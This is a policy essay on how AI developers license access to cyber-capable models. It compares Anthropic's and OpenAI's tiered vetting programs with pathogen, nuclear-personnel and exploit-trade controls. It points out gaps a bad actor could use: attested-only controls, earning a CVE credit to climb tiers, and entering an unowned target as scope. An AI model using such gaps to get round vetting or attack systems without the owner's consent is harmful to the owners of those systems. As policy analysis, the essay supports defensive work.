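# Vetting Access to Offensive AI: Lessons from Select Agents, Personnel Reliability Programs and the Exploit Trade

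## Pathogens, exploits and AI models as things people are vetted to use

Some AI models can find security flaws in software and write the code that attacks them. Their developers reserve that ability for people and organizations they have checked, and during 2026 the US government has joined in the checking. Such permission is a license, which lets a named person or organization use a restricted capability after vetting. The licensor, who grants, limits and withdraws the license, may be a company or a state. For decades, governments and private businesses have made similar decisions about other dangerous things, chiefly pathogens, nuclear weapons and secret knowledge of software flaws.

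### Flaws, and the code that attacks them

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not want. The US standards institute, NIST, also counts weaknesses in procedures and internal controls, but AI developers are most concerned with those in software. An exploit is working code, or a sequence of steps, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Many bugs never lead to an exploit, and building one has traditionally taken considerable skill.

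A vulnerability is a zero-day if the software's maker does not know about it, and so has had zero days to fix it. The term also refers to an exploit of such a flaw. NIST's glossary entry *Zero Day Attack* covers hardware and firmware as well. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can write a patch, an update that removes the flaw, which everyone who runs the software then has to install.

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find vulnerabilities and write working exploits with little human help. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), presented to a US House subcommittee, gives a short history of such models. In a 2024 government contest, an AI agent found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a common database. In 2025, Berkeley researchers used the leading models of the day to find 15 zero-days in open-source code, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20. In April 2026, Anthropic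 announced that a preview of its Claude Mythos model had found thousands within weeks. These included flaws in every major operating system and browser, and the oldest had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, under the name Project Glasswing.

Meserole, who runs an industry body that the leading developers belong to, told Congress that none of this was a sudden jump. Part of his evidence was that Mythos scored 93% on a software engineering benchmark, against a forecast of 87%. But a benchmark capped at 100% is a poor way to detect a jump, and the rise from 20 zero-days to thousands in under a year looks a lot like a sudden jump.

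Defenders and attackers want the same thing from such a model and would ask for it in the same words. A defender may want a working exploit because the surest way to test a patch is to attack the patched system. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how vetting changed the response to a request for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. An ordinary user got a warning or a polite refusal, with an offer of safer help such as a scanner for affected versions. A vetted user who typed the same words got the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and instructions.

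OpenAI then tried a request to run the exploit against a live server at a given address. The model available to vetted users declined. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a version for a smaller group of users, built the attack and tested it on a local copy. Such an attack could be a paid security test or a crime, depending on whether the server's owner agreed to it, and the request doesn't establish that. These examples are OpenAI's own and are weak evidence of how often the safeguards get such cases right, but they show why reading the request more carefully is not enough. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledges that safeguards both strong and precise enough are "a major challenge". Developers therefore consider who is making the request as well as what it says.

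Vetted users of AI models often gain permission more than capability. OpenAI trained its first GPT‑5.5‑Cyber preview mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT‑5.5. In October 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5.5, which it sells to the general public, as its most capable cyber model yet. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the public version blocks most cyber work, and approved security professionals face fewer blocks.

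### The older systems

In 1995 a US microbiologist bought three vials of plague bacteria under false pretenses. The microbiologist was convicted of mail and wire fraud, because obtaining such organisms was easy and legal at the time. In 1996 Congress responded by requiring a list of dangerous agents and the registration of laboratories that transferred them. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it added rules on who may have access at all. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025), run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture, grew out of those laws. Its list held 63 pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, in late 2025, and 230 institutions were registered in 2024, more than a third of them academic. Officials assess whether each institution can keep the material safe, and inspectors visit, sometimes unannounced. The FBI also conducts a security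 risk assessment of each person, checking them against a fixed list of legal disqualifiers. Since 2012, access to the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, has also required a suitability assessment, in which the employer judges, initially and on a continuing basis, whether someone who isn't legally disqualified should have access.

The US military has run a personnel reliability program for nuclear weapons since the early 1960s. *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, counted about 66,500 people in it in 1990, 1,800 of them civilians. Commanders must continually judge whether each person is dependable. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025), a certifying official reviews a nominee's background investigation, personnel file and health records and then holds an interview, and everyone selected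 is subject to drug testing. Under the Department of Defense's governing manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, and they agree to let officials look at their medical, police, employment and credit records. The certifying official can suspend someone from nuclear duties without starting formal decertification, which makes it easier to act on a doubt.

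Exploit brokers have no founding law and no public register. They buy exploits from researchers and sell them to governments or other customers, a trade that goes back at least to the early 2000s. One large buyer is Crowdfense in the United Arab Emirates, which Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* lists with a $30 million budget for purchases in 2024. Each broker decides what to ask of its customers. Netragard, a security firm that has its own exploit-buying program, writes that brokers may serve one or more of three markets, including national and international ones. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studies the trade, told the Lawfare podcast that a researcher who sells through a middleman does not necessarily know who will end up using the zero-day, especially when middlemen sell to other middlemen. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* attributes the lack of public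 knowledge about these firms to the private nature of their deals. States can still sanction brokers, as the United States did with a Russia-based network in February 2026 (Lis, Streatfeild and colleagues, 2026, *US Sanctions Russian Zero‑Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*).

Governments stockpile zero-days too, and buy some of them. Leaked CIA files showed 14 exploits for Apple's iPhone software, four of them purchased, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*. Since 2010 the United States has had a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it for spying and attack. National Security Council staff oversee it, and the agencies with a stake argue their side. Officials assess the flaw, not an applicant, by asking how useful it is, how much harm it could do,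 and how likely someone else is to find it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if flaws last a long time and others seldom rediscover them, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose. The question of who deserves to know comes up only after officials decide to disclose a flaw and someone has to choose who hears first.

### Licensing a developer and licensing a user

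Arguments about "licensing AI" conflate a developer's license, which lets a company release a model, with a user's license, which lets a person or organization work with it.

*Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored selected organizations' access to Mythos in June 2026, after the government gave permission. The government's decision to permit the developer to redeploy the model is different from the decision Anthropic makes when a hospital or a security firm applies for access. US Executive Order 14409 involves both kinds of decision. Designating a covered frontier model, one that a classified benchmark identifies as having advanced cyber capabilities, is a judgment about the model, while choosing trusted partners, the organizations that receive such a model before general release, is a judgment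 about users.

A developer's license depends on test results and safeguards, and one decision covers everyone who will ever use the model. Users' licenses depend on identity, purpose and conduct. There are many of them, and they become outdated as people change jobs and organizations change owners. A mistake in licensing a developer reaches the whole public, while a mistake in licensing a user reaches only that license holder and anyone they pass the capability to.

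The pathogen and nuclear programs license users, and exploit brokers choose among them, so their lessons are mostly about users. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt use "differential access" to mean shaping who can use cyber-capable models so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. They also note that this policy depends on the developer to keep the model secure, because restricting a model to a few defenders makes it an attractive target for thieves, and vetting users does no good if someone steals it.

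### What a licensor can count, watch and take back

How much a license can do depends on what it covers. With hosted access, the model stays on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers send it requests. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights.

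| | Pathogen sample | Exploit | Hosted model access | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a holder copy it? | Yes, by growing it, with a laboratory and some skill | Yes, perfectly and at once | No, though outputs can train an imitation | Yes, perfectly |
| Can the licensor count it? | Holders and vials, yes; organisms, no | No | Yes: accounts and seats | Only while the developer keeps every copy |
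| Does anyone log its use? | The laboratory does, and inspectors check | Only the user, if anyone | The developer does, with exceptions | Only whoever runs it |
| Can the licensor withdraw it? | Yes, by closing the registration and removing the material | No | Yes, quickly, but not the past outputs | No, once a copy is out |
| Does it lose value once a defense exists? | Partly | Mostly, as users install the patch | Little | Little |

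Copying comes first because the other rows mostly follow from it. A thief can grow more of a bacterium from a trace, but a toxin such as ricin does not multiply. Exploits and model weights are files, so they can be copied. A customer with hosted access can copy only the model's answers, but a rival with enough answers can train a second model to imitate the first, a technique called distillation. Meserole warned that distillation transfers the capabilities without the safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the result once somebody releases it openly.

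Counting works best for hosted access, where an organization's administrators assign seats. For pathogens, the government keeps a national database of who possesses what, and laboratories must report losses. The Federal Select Agent Program says there has been no confirmed theft from a registered institution since 2003. That is a good record, but an inventory counts vials, and the count doesn't change if someone grows a second culture from the first and walks out with it. Exploits are even harder to count, because a buyer who pays for exclusivity may still find, as the Council on Foreign Relations warns, that the seller has sold the same exploit to others.

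Only hosted access lets the licensor see what the license holder does, request by request. Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, says that the program requires data retention and, by default, human review of automated safety flags. Some organizations have an exemption that lets them use the program without data retention, and if they include the largest customers, Anthropic retains the least data on the heaviest use. A pathogen laboratory keeps its own records, so inspectors depend on the honesty of the people they inspect. The seller of an exploit cannot see how the buyer uses it after the sale.

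Hosted access looks most attractive to a licensor when access has to be withdrawn. Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant", and it can do so without a site visit. Pathogen regulators can suspend or revoke a registration, in part or in full, but someone then has to secure or destroy the physical material. Neither kind of withdrawal affects what the holder has already taken away. Once a vetted user has obtained an exploit from a hosted model, everything in the second column of the table applies to it.

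The last row, on defenses, is the least clear-cut. Smallpox has had a vaccine for two centuries, but its virus is still on the select agent list, partly because few people under fifty have been vaccinated. An exploit depends much more on secrecy. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) reports the best-known figures, from the research organization RAND, which found that zero-days lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public and that a working exploit took a median of 22 days to build. RAND studied about 200 exploits that one private group had built between 2002 and 2016. Human experts built them before cyber-capable models existed, and with thousands of new vulnerabilities found in a few weeks, both times are probably much shorter now.

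A published patch stops an exploit from working only on machines that have installed it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that hospitals and utilities run their systems all day and often cannot patch every flaw. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that the Glasswing partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The AI model itself is only slightly less useful after a patch appears. It can look for another flaw, or it can read the public notice and write an exploit for unpatched machines, as GPT‑5.5 did with the React bug.

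## How AI developers vet users of cyber-capable models

A trusted-access program relaxes a model's cyber safeguards for users whom the developer has vetted. OpenAI opened one, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Anthropic followed in April with Project Glasswing, inviting the organizations it decided most needed the model. By December both companies ran tiered application systems, which were similar in outline but treated small applicants very differently.

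### From guest list to application form

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organizations based in more than 15 countries, partly to bring in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looked for organizations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to find who needs the model most urgently, but it doesn't show whether an organization would handle the model safely. To address that, Anthropic required each new organization to meet security requirements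 before getting access.

A hand-picked list could not grow fast enough to meet the need for access. In the June announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Security teams outside Glasswing could apply to an early version of the Cyber Verification Program, but *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this version reduced safeguards only on the Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program into one program with three tiers.

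Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The figure doesn't measure how many of the flaws were fixed. Two days after the merger, Anthropic added a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models and on-site engineers to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks.

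Until June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), organizations approved by OpenAI mainly used its cyber models on systems they owned or had permission to test. OpenAI then started a partner program for security vendors that wanted to use the models in their products. In August it split access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, named after its cybersecurity product line. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* promises safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive security work", and OpenAI warns approved users that they will still meet some refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) therefore overstates the change when it describes Blue as access to the GPT-5.6 Sol model without its system-level guardrails.

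Anthropic gives all three of its access tiers the same models, including the newest, but varies what people may do with them. OpenAI instead varies which models will carry out users' requests.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Most users never need the program, because the public models will review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts for anyone. A security team applies when the safeguards block its work, such as confirming that a flaw is exploitable or running a penetration test, a trial attack that a system's owner authorizes to find weak points.

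An organization submits one application to Anthropic through an owner or administrator of its account, giving its legal name, address and business registration number. Individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. All applicants describe their security work, and the remaining requirements depend on the tier.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
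| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, development of exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
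| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

**Defense Access** is for security teams, critical infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers and bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards. Claims Journal says eligible researchers have a record of reported vulnerabilities, but Anthropic doesn't include such a record in its list of what to prepare for this tier. Applicants attest that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and that they replace API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a long password that lets a program use the model, and anyone who steals one can use it. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys in this tier and will require phishing-resistant authentication, such as a hardware key, which a fake login page cannot capture.

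On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organization, so one approved application can loosen the safeguards for people who do no security work.

In April about 50 organizations could use a Mythos model. In December anyone with a paid plan, a passport and a plausible account of their security work can apply for access to one and may get an answer in two days. The price has dropped from $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for Mythos Preview to $8 for its successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Standards have loosened less than these changes suggest, because Defense Access does not cover penetration testing or exploit development, and the general public can already use the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its cyber work.

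**Red Team Access** requires evidence of who the applicants are and what they have done, which varies by type of applicant. A company's in-house red team, which attacks its employer's systems to test them, must show that the company has a serious security program. The proof can be a current certificate under the security standard ISO 27001 or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least 12 months. The company names the team and its leader, gives the team's approximate headcount, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also shows the team's skill through professional certificates, public research or a redacted report of an internal test. Government red teams provide the same evidence, except for proof of a security program.

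A testing firm needs far less. It qualifies for consideration with any one of four things in its own name:

- a listing as an organization that may assign CVE numbers, the public catalogue numbers for known vulnerabilities
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams
- a recent credit for finding a vulnerability in the CVE catalogue
- an accreditation, such as CREST or the British government's CHECK scheme

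Red Team applicants must attest that they use phishing-resistant authentication, company-domain accounts, devices that the organization controls, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks. Anthropic's help page is inconsistent about API keys. Applicants attest that they replace keys every seven days, but the setup instructions require them to turn keys off. A workspace, the part of an account where the access applies, stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements, so the stricter rule probably governs.

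The cap of 75 users includes every administrator. If an organization exceeds it, all of its workspaces lose this access until the number comes back down. Administrators may add only members of the team named in the application.

**Specialized Access** is for teams authorized to attack the most sensitive systems, such as flight operating systems, power grids and the infrastructure for transfers between banks. Operating such a system is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic directs most operators to the Defense tier. Applicants must show that they have authority to test these systems and list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. In addition to the Red Team controls, they need single sign-on, which puts every login under the organization's central control, and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

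The roughly 200 existing Glasswing members enter the Specialized tier, which has the fewest restrictions, without seeking new approval for current models. Anthropic chose them for the importance of the software they defend, whereas new applicants must show a need for high-risk offensive testing.

Applicants who qualify only for a lower tier than they requested receive it while the review continues, and anyone Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days. In October Anthropic also published the factors that count against an applicant, including a main business outside cyber defense, an identity that Anthropic cannot confirm, and a legal environment in which someone could compel access. It also wrote that it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These factors had disappeared from its help page by early December, but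 Anthropic may still weigh them.

No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, or election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but this rule catches only attackers who state their intent.

For Mythos models, Anthropic retains the program's data for 30 days by default, with an exemption that covers internal use. Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting AI models, does not yet support the program's human review of safety flags, so Anthropic offers the program there only to organizations with an exemption. As a result, the only Bedrock customers who can join for now are those whose requests Anthropic does not keep. Anthropic plans to replace the exemption with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on records stored in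 the customer's own infrastructure.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Adults can apply as individuals, and organizations apply through an administrator. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. Only organizations can apply for it, although OpenAI has let in some individuals as exceptions.

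The effect of a Blue license depends on the model. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models. On the stronger GPT-6 Astra and on the 6.1 models, a Blue user gets the standard safeguards unless the organization also has Red approval. On the 6.2 models, the newest, only Red reduces refusals. A defender who wants OpenAI's latest model with fewer refusals therefore has to qualify for the offensive tier, even for purely defensive work. Anthropic's Defense tier does not have this limitation.

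Red approval also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained specifically for security work. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, requires separate approval in addition to Red. By default, users of GPT-6 Cyber on the API, which lets programs call the model, must also list in advance the network addresses their requests will come from. Every organization with Red approval must enforce single sign-on.

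OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out how organizations apply for access. After the administrator applies for Blue, OpenAI may ask the organization to complete a "Know Your Business" check run by Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself. For Red, the account owner must contact an OpenAI account representative. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It tells applicants that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access.

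OpenAI's help pages for organizations do not list accepted documents, a cap on users or a target review time. Applicants cannot know beforehand what evidence would be enough, and rejected applicants have little basis for working out what was missing. Publishing a list, as Anthropic does, seems the better choice, particularly for small firms without an account representative to ask. A published list also helps impostors prepare, but most of the proofs on Anthropic's list are hard to forge because they sit in registries that third parties maintain.

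OpenAI's controls are tighter in one respect, because approval alone does not turn on Daybreak. An administrator must enable it for particular roles or projects, and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user who signs in through ChatGPT must also turn it on before making a request. An approved employee's ordinary work therefore stays under ordinary safeguards. Daybreak approval does not include an exemption from retention.

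Under Daybreak's rules, users may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI also bars them from using Daybreak for customers. It defines internal use as work by the organization's own team and excludes "externally offered security services," among other things. A separate Daybreak Cyber Partner Program covers those services. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says approved partners can use the models in security products, managed services and customer engagements.

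### A five-person firm applies

Suppose five people run a penetration-testing firm. They registered it three years ago, and its website describes its services. Three of them hold the OSCP, a certificate in offensive security. The firm has no accreditation and is not credited with any vulnerability in the CVE catalogue. All its income comes from attacking clients' systems with their written consent.

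The firm's first obstacle at Anthropic may be its subscription. A group of five might well be on a Team plan, which qualifies only for Defense Access, so it would need an Enterprise or API account before it could request Red Team Access. The firm also has none of the four standard proofs, but it can provide everything required by Anthropic's separate route for smaller testing firms. That route requires registration at least a year old, public information about the firm's services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

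The security controls are more of a burden. Five people who work on their own laptops would have to switch to firm-controlled devices and restrict outbound network traffic. They would also have to attest to background checks, and in a firm this small the owners would be commissioning checks on themselves. If they do this, the firm will probably get Red Team Access after a review that currently takes more than two weeks. In the meantime it can use Defense Access.

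At this point the firm may use the model to develop exploits, but only for use on its own systems. Work for clients needs a further application, which takes about a week. The firm would register its penetration tests as a managed service, in which its own staff run the model and clients receive only finished reports that the staff have reviewed. Penetration testers usually work this way, so the firm should pass. It must also name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. If it starts client work before Anthropic approves the service, Anthropic can remove it from the program.

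If the firm had registered eight months ago, or had only one certified tester, it would fail the small-firm route and probably end up with Defense Access, which would let it check suspected flaws but not run penetration tests. With a single recent CVE credit in its name, it could still be considered for Red Team Access, regardless of its age or how few certificates it held. A CVE credit used to be fair evidence of skill and effort, but it is becoming weaker evidence because AI models now find vulnerabilities by the thousand and Defense Access permits users to confirm them. A new firm could plausibly use Defense Access to earn a CVE credit, then use that credit to apply for Red Team Access.

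If a client asked the firm to test a power grid, the firm could apply for Specialized Access, but it would have to show its authority to test such systems and explain why Red Team Access was not enough. It would most likely keep the Red Team tier. The firm could not use the client's license, because Anthropic wants outside testers to apply for themselves. If the firm wanted to sell clients a tool that let them prompt the model directly, Anthropic would turn the firm down, since it does not yet take applications for such products.

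OpenAI would probably approve the firm for Daybreak Blue if it passed the business check, and the firm could use Blue on its own code but not for its main business of serving clients. The clients' written consent satisfies the rule about authorized systems, but Daybreak's internal-use rule excludes security services for outsiders. Approval for Red would not help, because the same exclusion applies there.

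The firm's remaining option is the partner program. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes the partners as leading security companies, systems integrators and specialist firms, so the firm would have to persuade OpenAI that it qualifies as a specialist. If it fails, it will compete for clients against partners that can use the models for the same kind of work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that competitive advantage in cybersecurity, which used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure, now depends partly on access to models. That would put a five-person firm, whose main asset is talent, at a disadvantage.

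The firm's clients can also turn to products from either developer that use a strong model without letting users talk to it. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, scans a company's code with a Mythos model and returns findings and suggested fixes, but the user cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic reasons that the riskiest behavior occurs when users have direct access and can steer the model. Products like this are therefore easier to offer widely, and they reduce the need for licenses. They do not help penetration testers, who need the exploits these products don't provide.

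### What the developers check and what they take on trust

Both companies check some facts about an applicant and accept the applicant's word for others. Neither investigates applicants the way the FBI checks people who want to work with select agents.

| Fact | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The organization exists | Checks its registration details | Checks through Persona, when it asks for this |
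| An individual's identity | Checks a photo ID, sometimes with a live selfie | Checks identity |
| Skill and track record | Checks public registries and certificates, accepts redacted documents | Asks about them, but lists no required proof |
| Number of users | Software enforces the cap | Lists no cap |
| Login and key settings | Software enforces the key rules, and the applicant attests to the rest | Requires single sign-on for Red, and verifies the security setup for GPT-6 Cyber |
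| Devices, network limits, background checks | The applicant attests | Lists no general requirement, except approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Purpose of the work | The applicant describes it | The applicant describes it |
| Consent of the target's owner | The user is responsible | The user is responsible |

The checks are strongest where software can do them, because an organization cannot persuade software to lift a seat limit or unblock a key. Public records are the next strongest. Anthropic prefers links that it can verify independently, and tells applicants that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Redacted documents are much weaker evidence because the firm decides what to black out, probably including the client's name, which a reviewer would need to check with the client.

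Anthropic vets the firm but relies on its word for nearly everything about the people inside it. The firm's administrators decide who gets a seat, within the cap and team named in the application, and the firm is responsible for background checks. This may be reasonable for a bank with a large personnel department, but it gives little protection if the person running the firm is the problem or if an approved firm hires badly. People without approval were using Mythos Preview as early as April, so controls on accounts and devices matter more than a firm's signed assurances.

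The evidence developers check mostly concerns competence. An offensive security certificate shows that its holder can break into systems, and a CVE credit shows that a firm has found at least one flaw, but neither shows that the applicant would get the system owner's permission first. A criminal group with some skill and a registered company could assemble much of the evidence requested from small firms, though it would have to forge the client reference.

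The developers know least about whether the target's owner has consented, which separates a penetration test from a crime. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone authorizes each test in advance. Its list for testing firms has no such item, although these firms attack other people's systems as their business. All users in the tier may do only authorized testing, so a firm that tests without authorization breaks the rules, but Anthropic would have to discover the violation.

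OpenAI has tried to build some of this restraint into the model. *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. This should help when an honest tester's agent strays from the client's server to a neighboring one, but a dishonest tester can enter a stranger's address as the scope. Neither company lists a check of who owns the target before the model starts work. One such check, which ordinary web services already use to confirm who controls a site, is to ask the owner to place a code on the server. Without a check like this, the developer can look for the lie only afterwards, in its logs, if it keeps them.

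## Deciding which capabilities need a license

Before a licensor can vet anyone, it has to decide which things need a license. Restricting too little lets dangerous material change hands without any check, while restricting too much makes defenders and researchers spend their time on applications. Regulators have tried a published list for pathogens, a written definition for hacking software and, since June 2026, a classified test for AI models. The list and the definition both misclassify some things, and the test is too new and too secret to judge.

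### The select agent list

The select agent list is in the federal regulations, mainly 42 CFR Part 73. In deciding what to list, health officials consider how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is, how it reaches people, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. They may also consider other factors, such as the needs of children. The Department of Agriculture weighs similar factors for diseases of animals and crops, including damage to trade in farm products. Officials weigh these factors by judgment, without a scoring formula, but the list is public, so a laboratory manager can look up an organism and know within minutes whether the rules apply.

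For Tier 1, officials also consider deliberate misuse. A 2010 executive order told them to single out the agents with the greatest risk of it and the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating damage to the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. Anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola are in Tier 1, and so is foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people but could ruin a country's livestock trade. The virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak is a select agent but not a Tier 1 agent.

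The select agent rules cover toxins only above a set amount, because toxins do not multiply. An investigator may hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin, 1,000 milligrams of ricin or 10,000 milligrams of T-2, a fungal poison, without registering. Each limit applies to the total under one principal investigator's control, so a university with twenty investigators could lawfully hold twenty times as much. Anyone who supplies these small amounts must still document that the recipient has a legitimate need for them. A developer could similarly limit how much each customer uses a hosted model, but a single session may be enough to produce a working exploit, so even a small allowance would not be safe.

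Laboratories can also ask officials to exclude a weakened strain by submitting evidence that it poses no severe threat. The Sterne strain of anthrax, long used in livestock vaccines, is excluded because it lacks a piece of DNA that the bacterium needs to cause severe disease. If someone restores a strain's virulence, the rules apply to it again. But in 2009 a researcher at the University of Chicago died after infection with an excluded strain of plague bacteria, weakened by a defect in how it takes up iron. The researcher had an undiagnosed condition that overloads the body with iron, which may have made up for the defect.

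Officials must review the list at least every two years. The review that ended in December 2024 removed five entries, three of them species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. Researchers had complained for years that listing these species held back work on vaccines. Removing an agent takes a proposal, public comments and a final rule, a process that took most of a year in this review.

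### Live anthrax in samples labeled dead

The list also excludes dead organisms, which makes sense as long as the method used to kill them worked. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, grew anthrax spores, killed them with gamma radiation and sent them to laboratories that needed harmless samples, for example to test detection equipment. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of those samples.

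A Defense Department review that July found that 86 laboratories in 20 states, the District of Columbia and seven foreign countries had received live spores over roughly a decade. Later counts, which included laboratories that received material second-hand, came to nearly 200. Of the 33 Dugway batches available for retesting, 17 contained live spores. The samples contained few live spores and nobody fell ill, but people had been handling live anthrax with precautions meant for dead material.

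The reviewers found no single root cause. The department's laboratories used different doses of radiation on different volumes and concentrations of spores, and had no scientific standard for which combinations worked. Dugway produced large batches and tested only a small part of each for live spores. Its staff may also have tested too soon, before damaged spores could recover and grow. All these weaknesses made it more likely that live material would be declared dead, and each clean result made the next one easier to believe. A later Army investigation described a complacent atmosphere at the site.

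Other laboratories made the same mistake as Dugway. GAO found 21 cases between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely, while the Select Agent Program had initially identified 10. Since 2017, laboratories have had to use a validated method, test for survivors and keep a signed certificate before they treat a killed agent as exempt.

AI testers could make the same kind of error. They may lack the prompts, software tools or budget to bring out everything a model can do, and a weak test setup would underrate one model after another. The consequences could be harder to reverse than at Dugway, where officials could trace the shipments and tell laboratories to destroy them. If a developer publishes a model's weights because testers judged it harmless, nobody can recall the copies.

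### Trying to define intrusion software

Exploits don't have species names as pathogens do, so export officials had to describe them. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civil and military uses. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, its members added controls related to "intrusion software". They defined this as software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. To meet the definition, the software must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside.

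That describes most serious exploits, so the members controlled the systems built to generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Controlling the software could have made a traveler with an infected phone an unlicensed exporter.

Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on technology, because in export law the word includes know-how. A researcher who explained an exploit to a colleague abroad, or reported a flaw to a foreign software maker, might have needed a license. Commercial penetration-testing tools also fit the description of controlled products about as well as spyware did. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules in May 2015, Google said it would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of export licenses. The department shelved its proposal, and US negotiators went back to Wassenaar.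 In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

The US controls took effect in March 2022 with a broad exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send the controlled items to most destinations without applying for a license. The exception does not cover embargoed countries, and it mostly excludes government customers in a wider group of countries that includes China. Exporters also lose it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission. After more than eight years of argument about what the software does, US officials settled on rules that depend largely on who the customer is and whether the target's owner has agreed.

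The definition suits AI models poorly. A general model that can write exploits is arguably not "specially designed" to generate intrusion software. A model trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, comes closer to meeting the definition, even though the general model may be more capable of attacks.

### Covered frontier models

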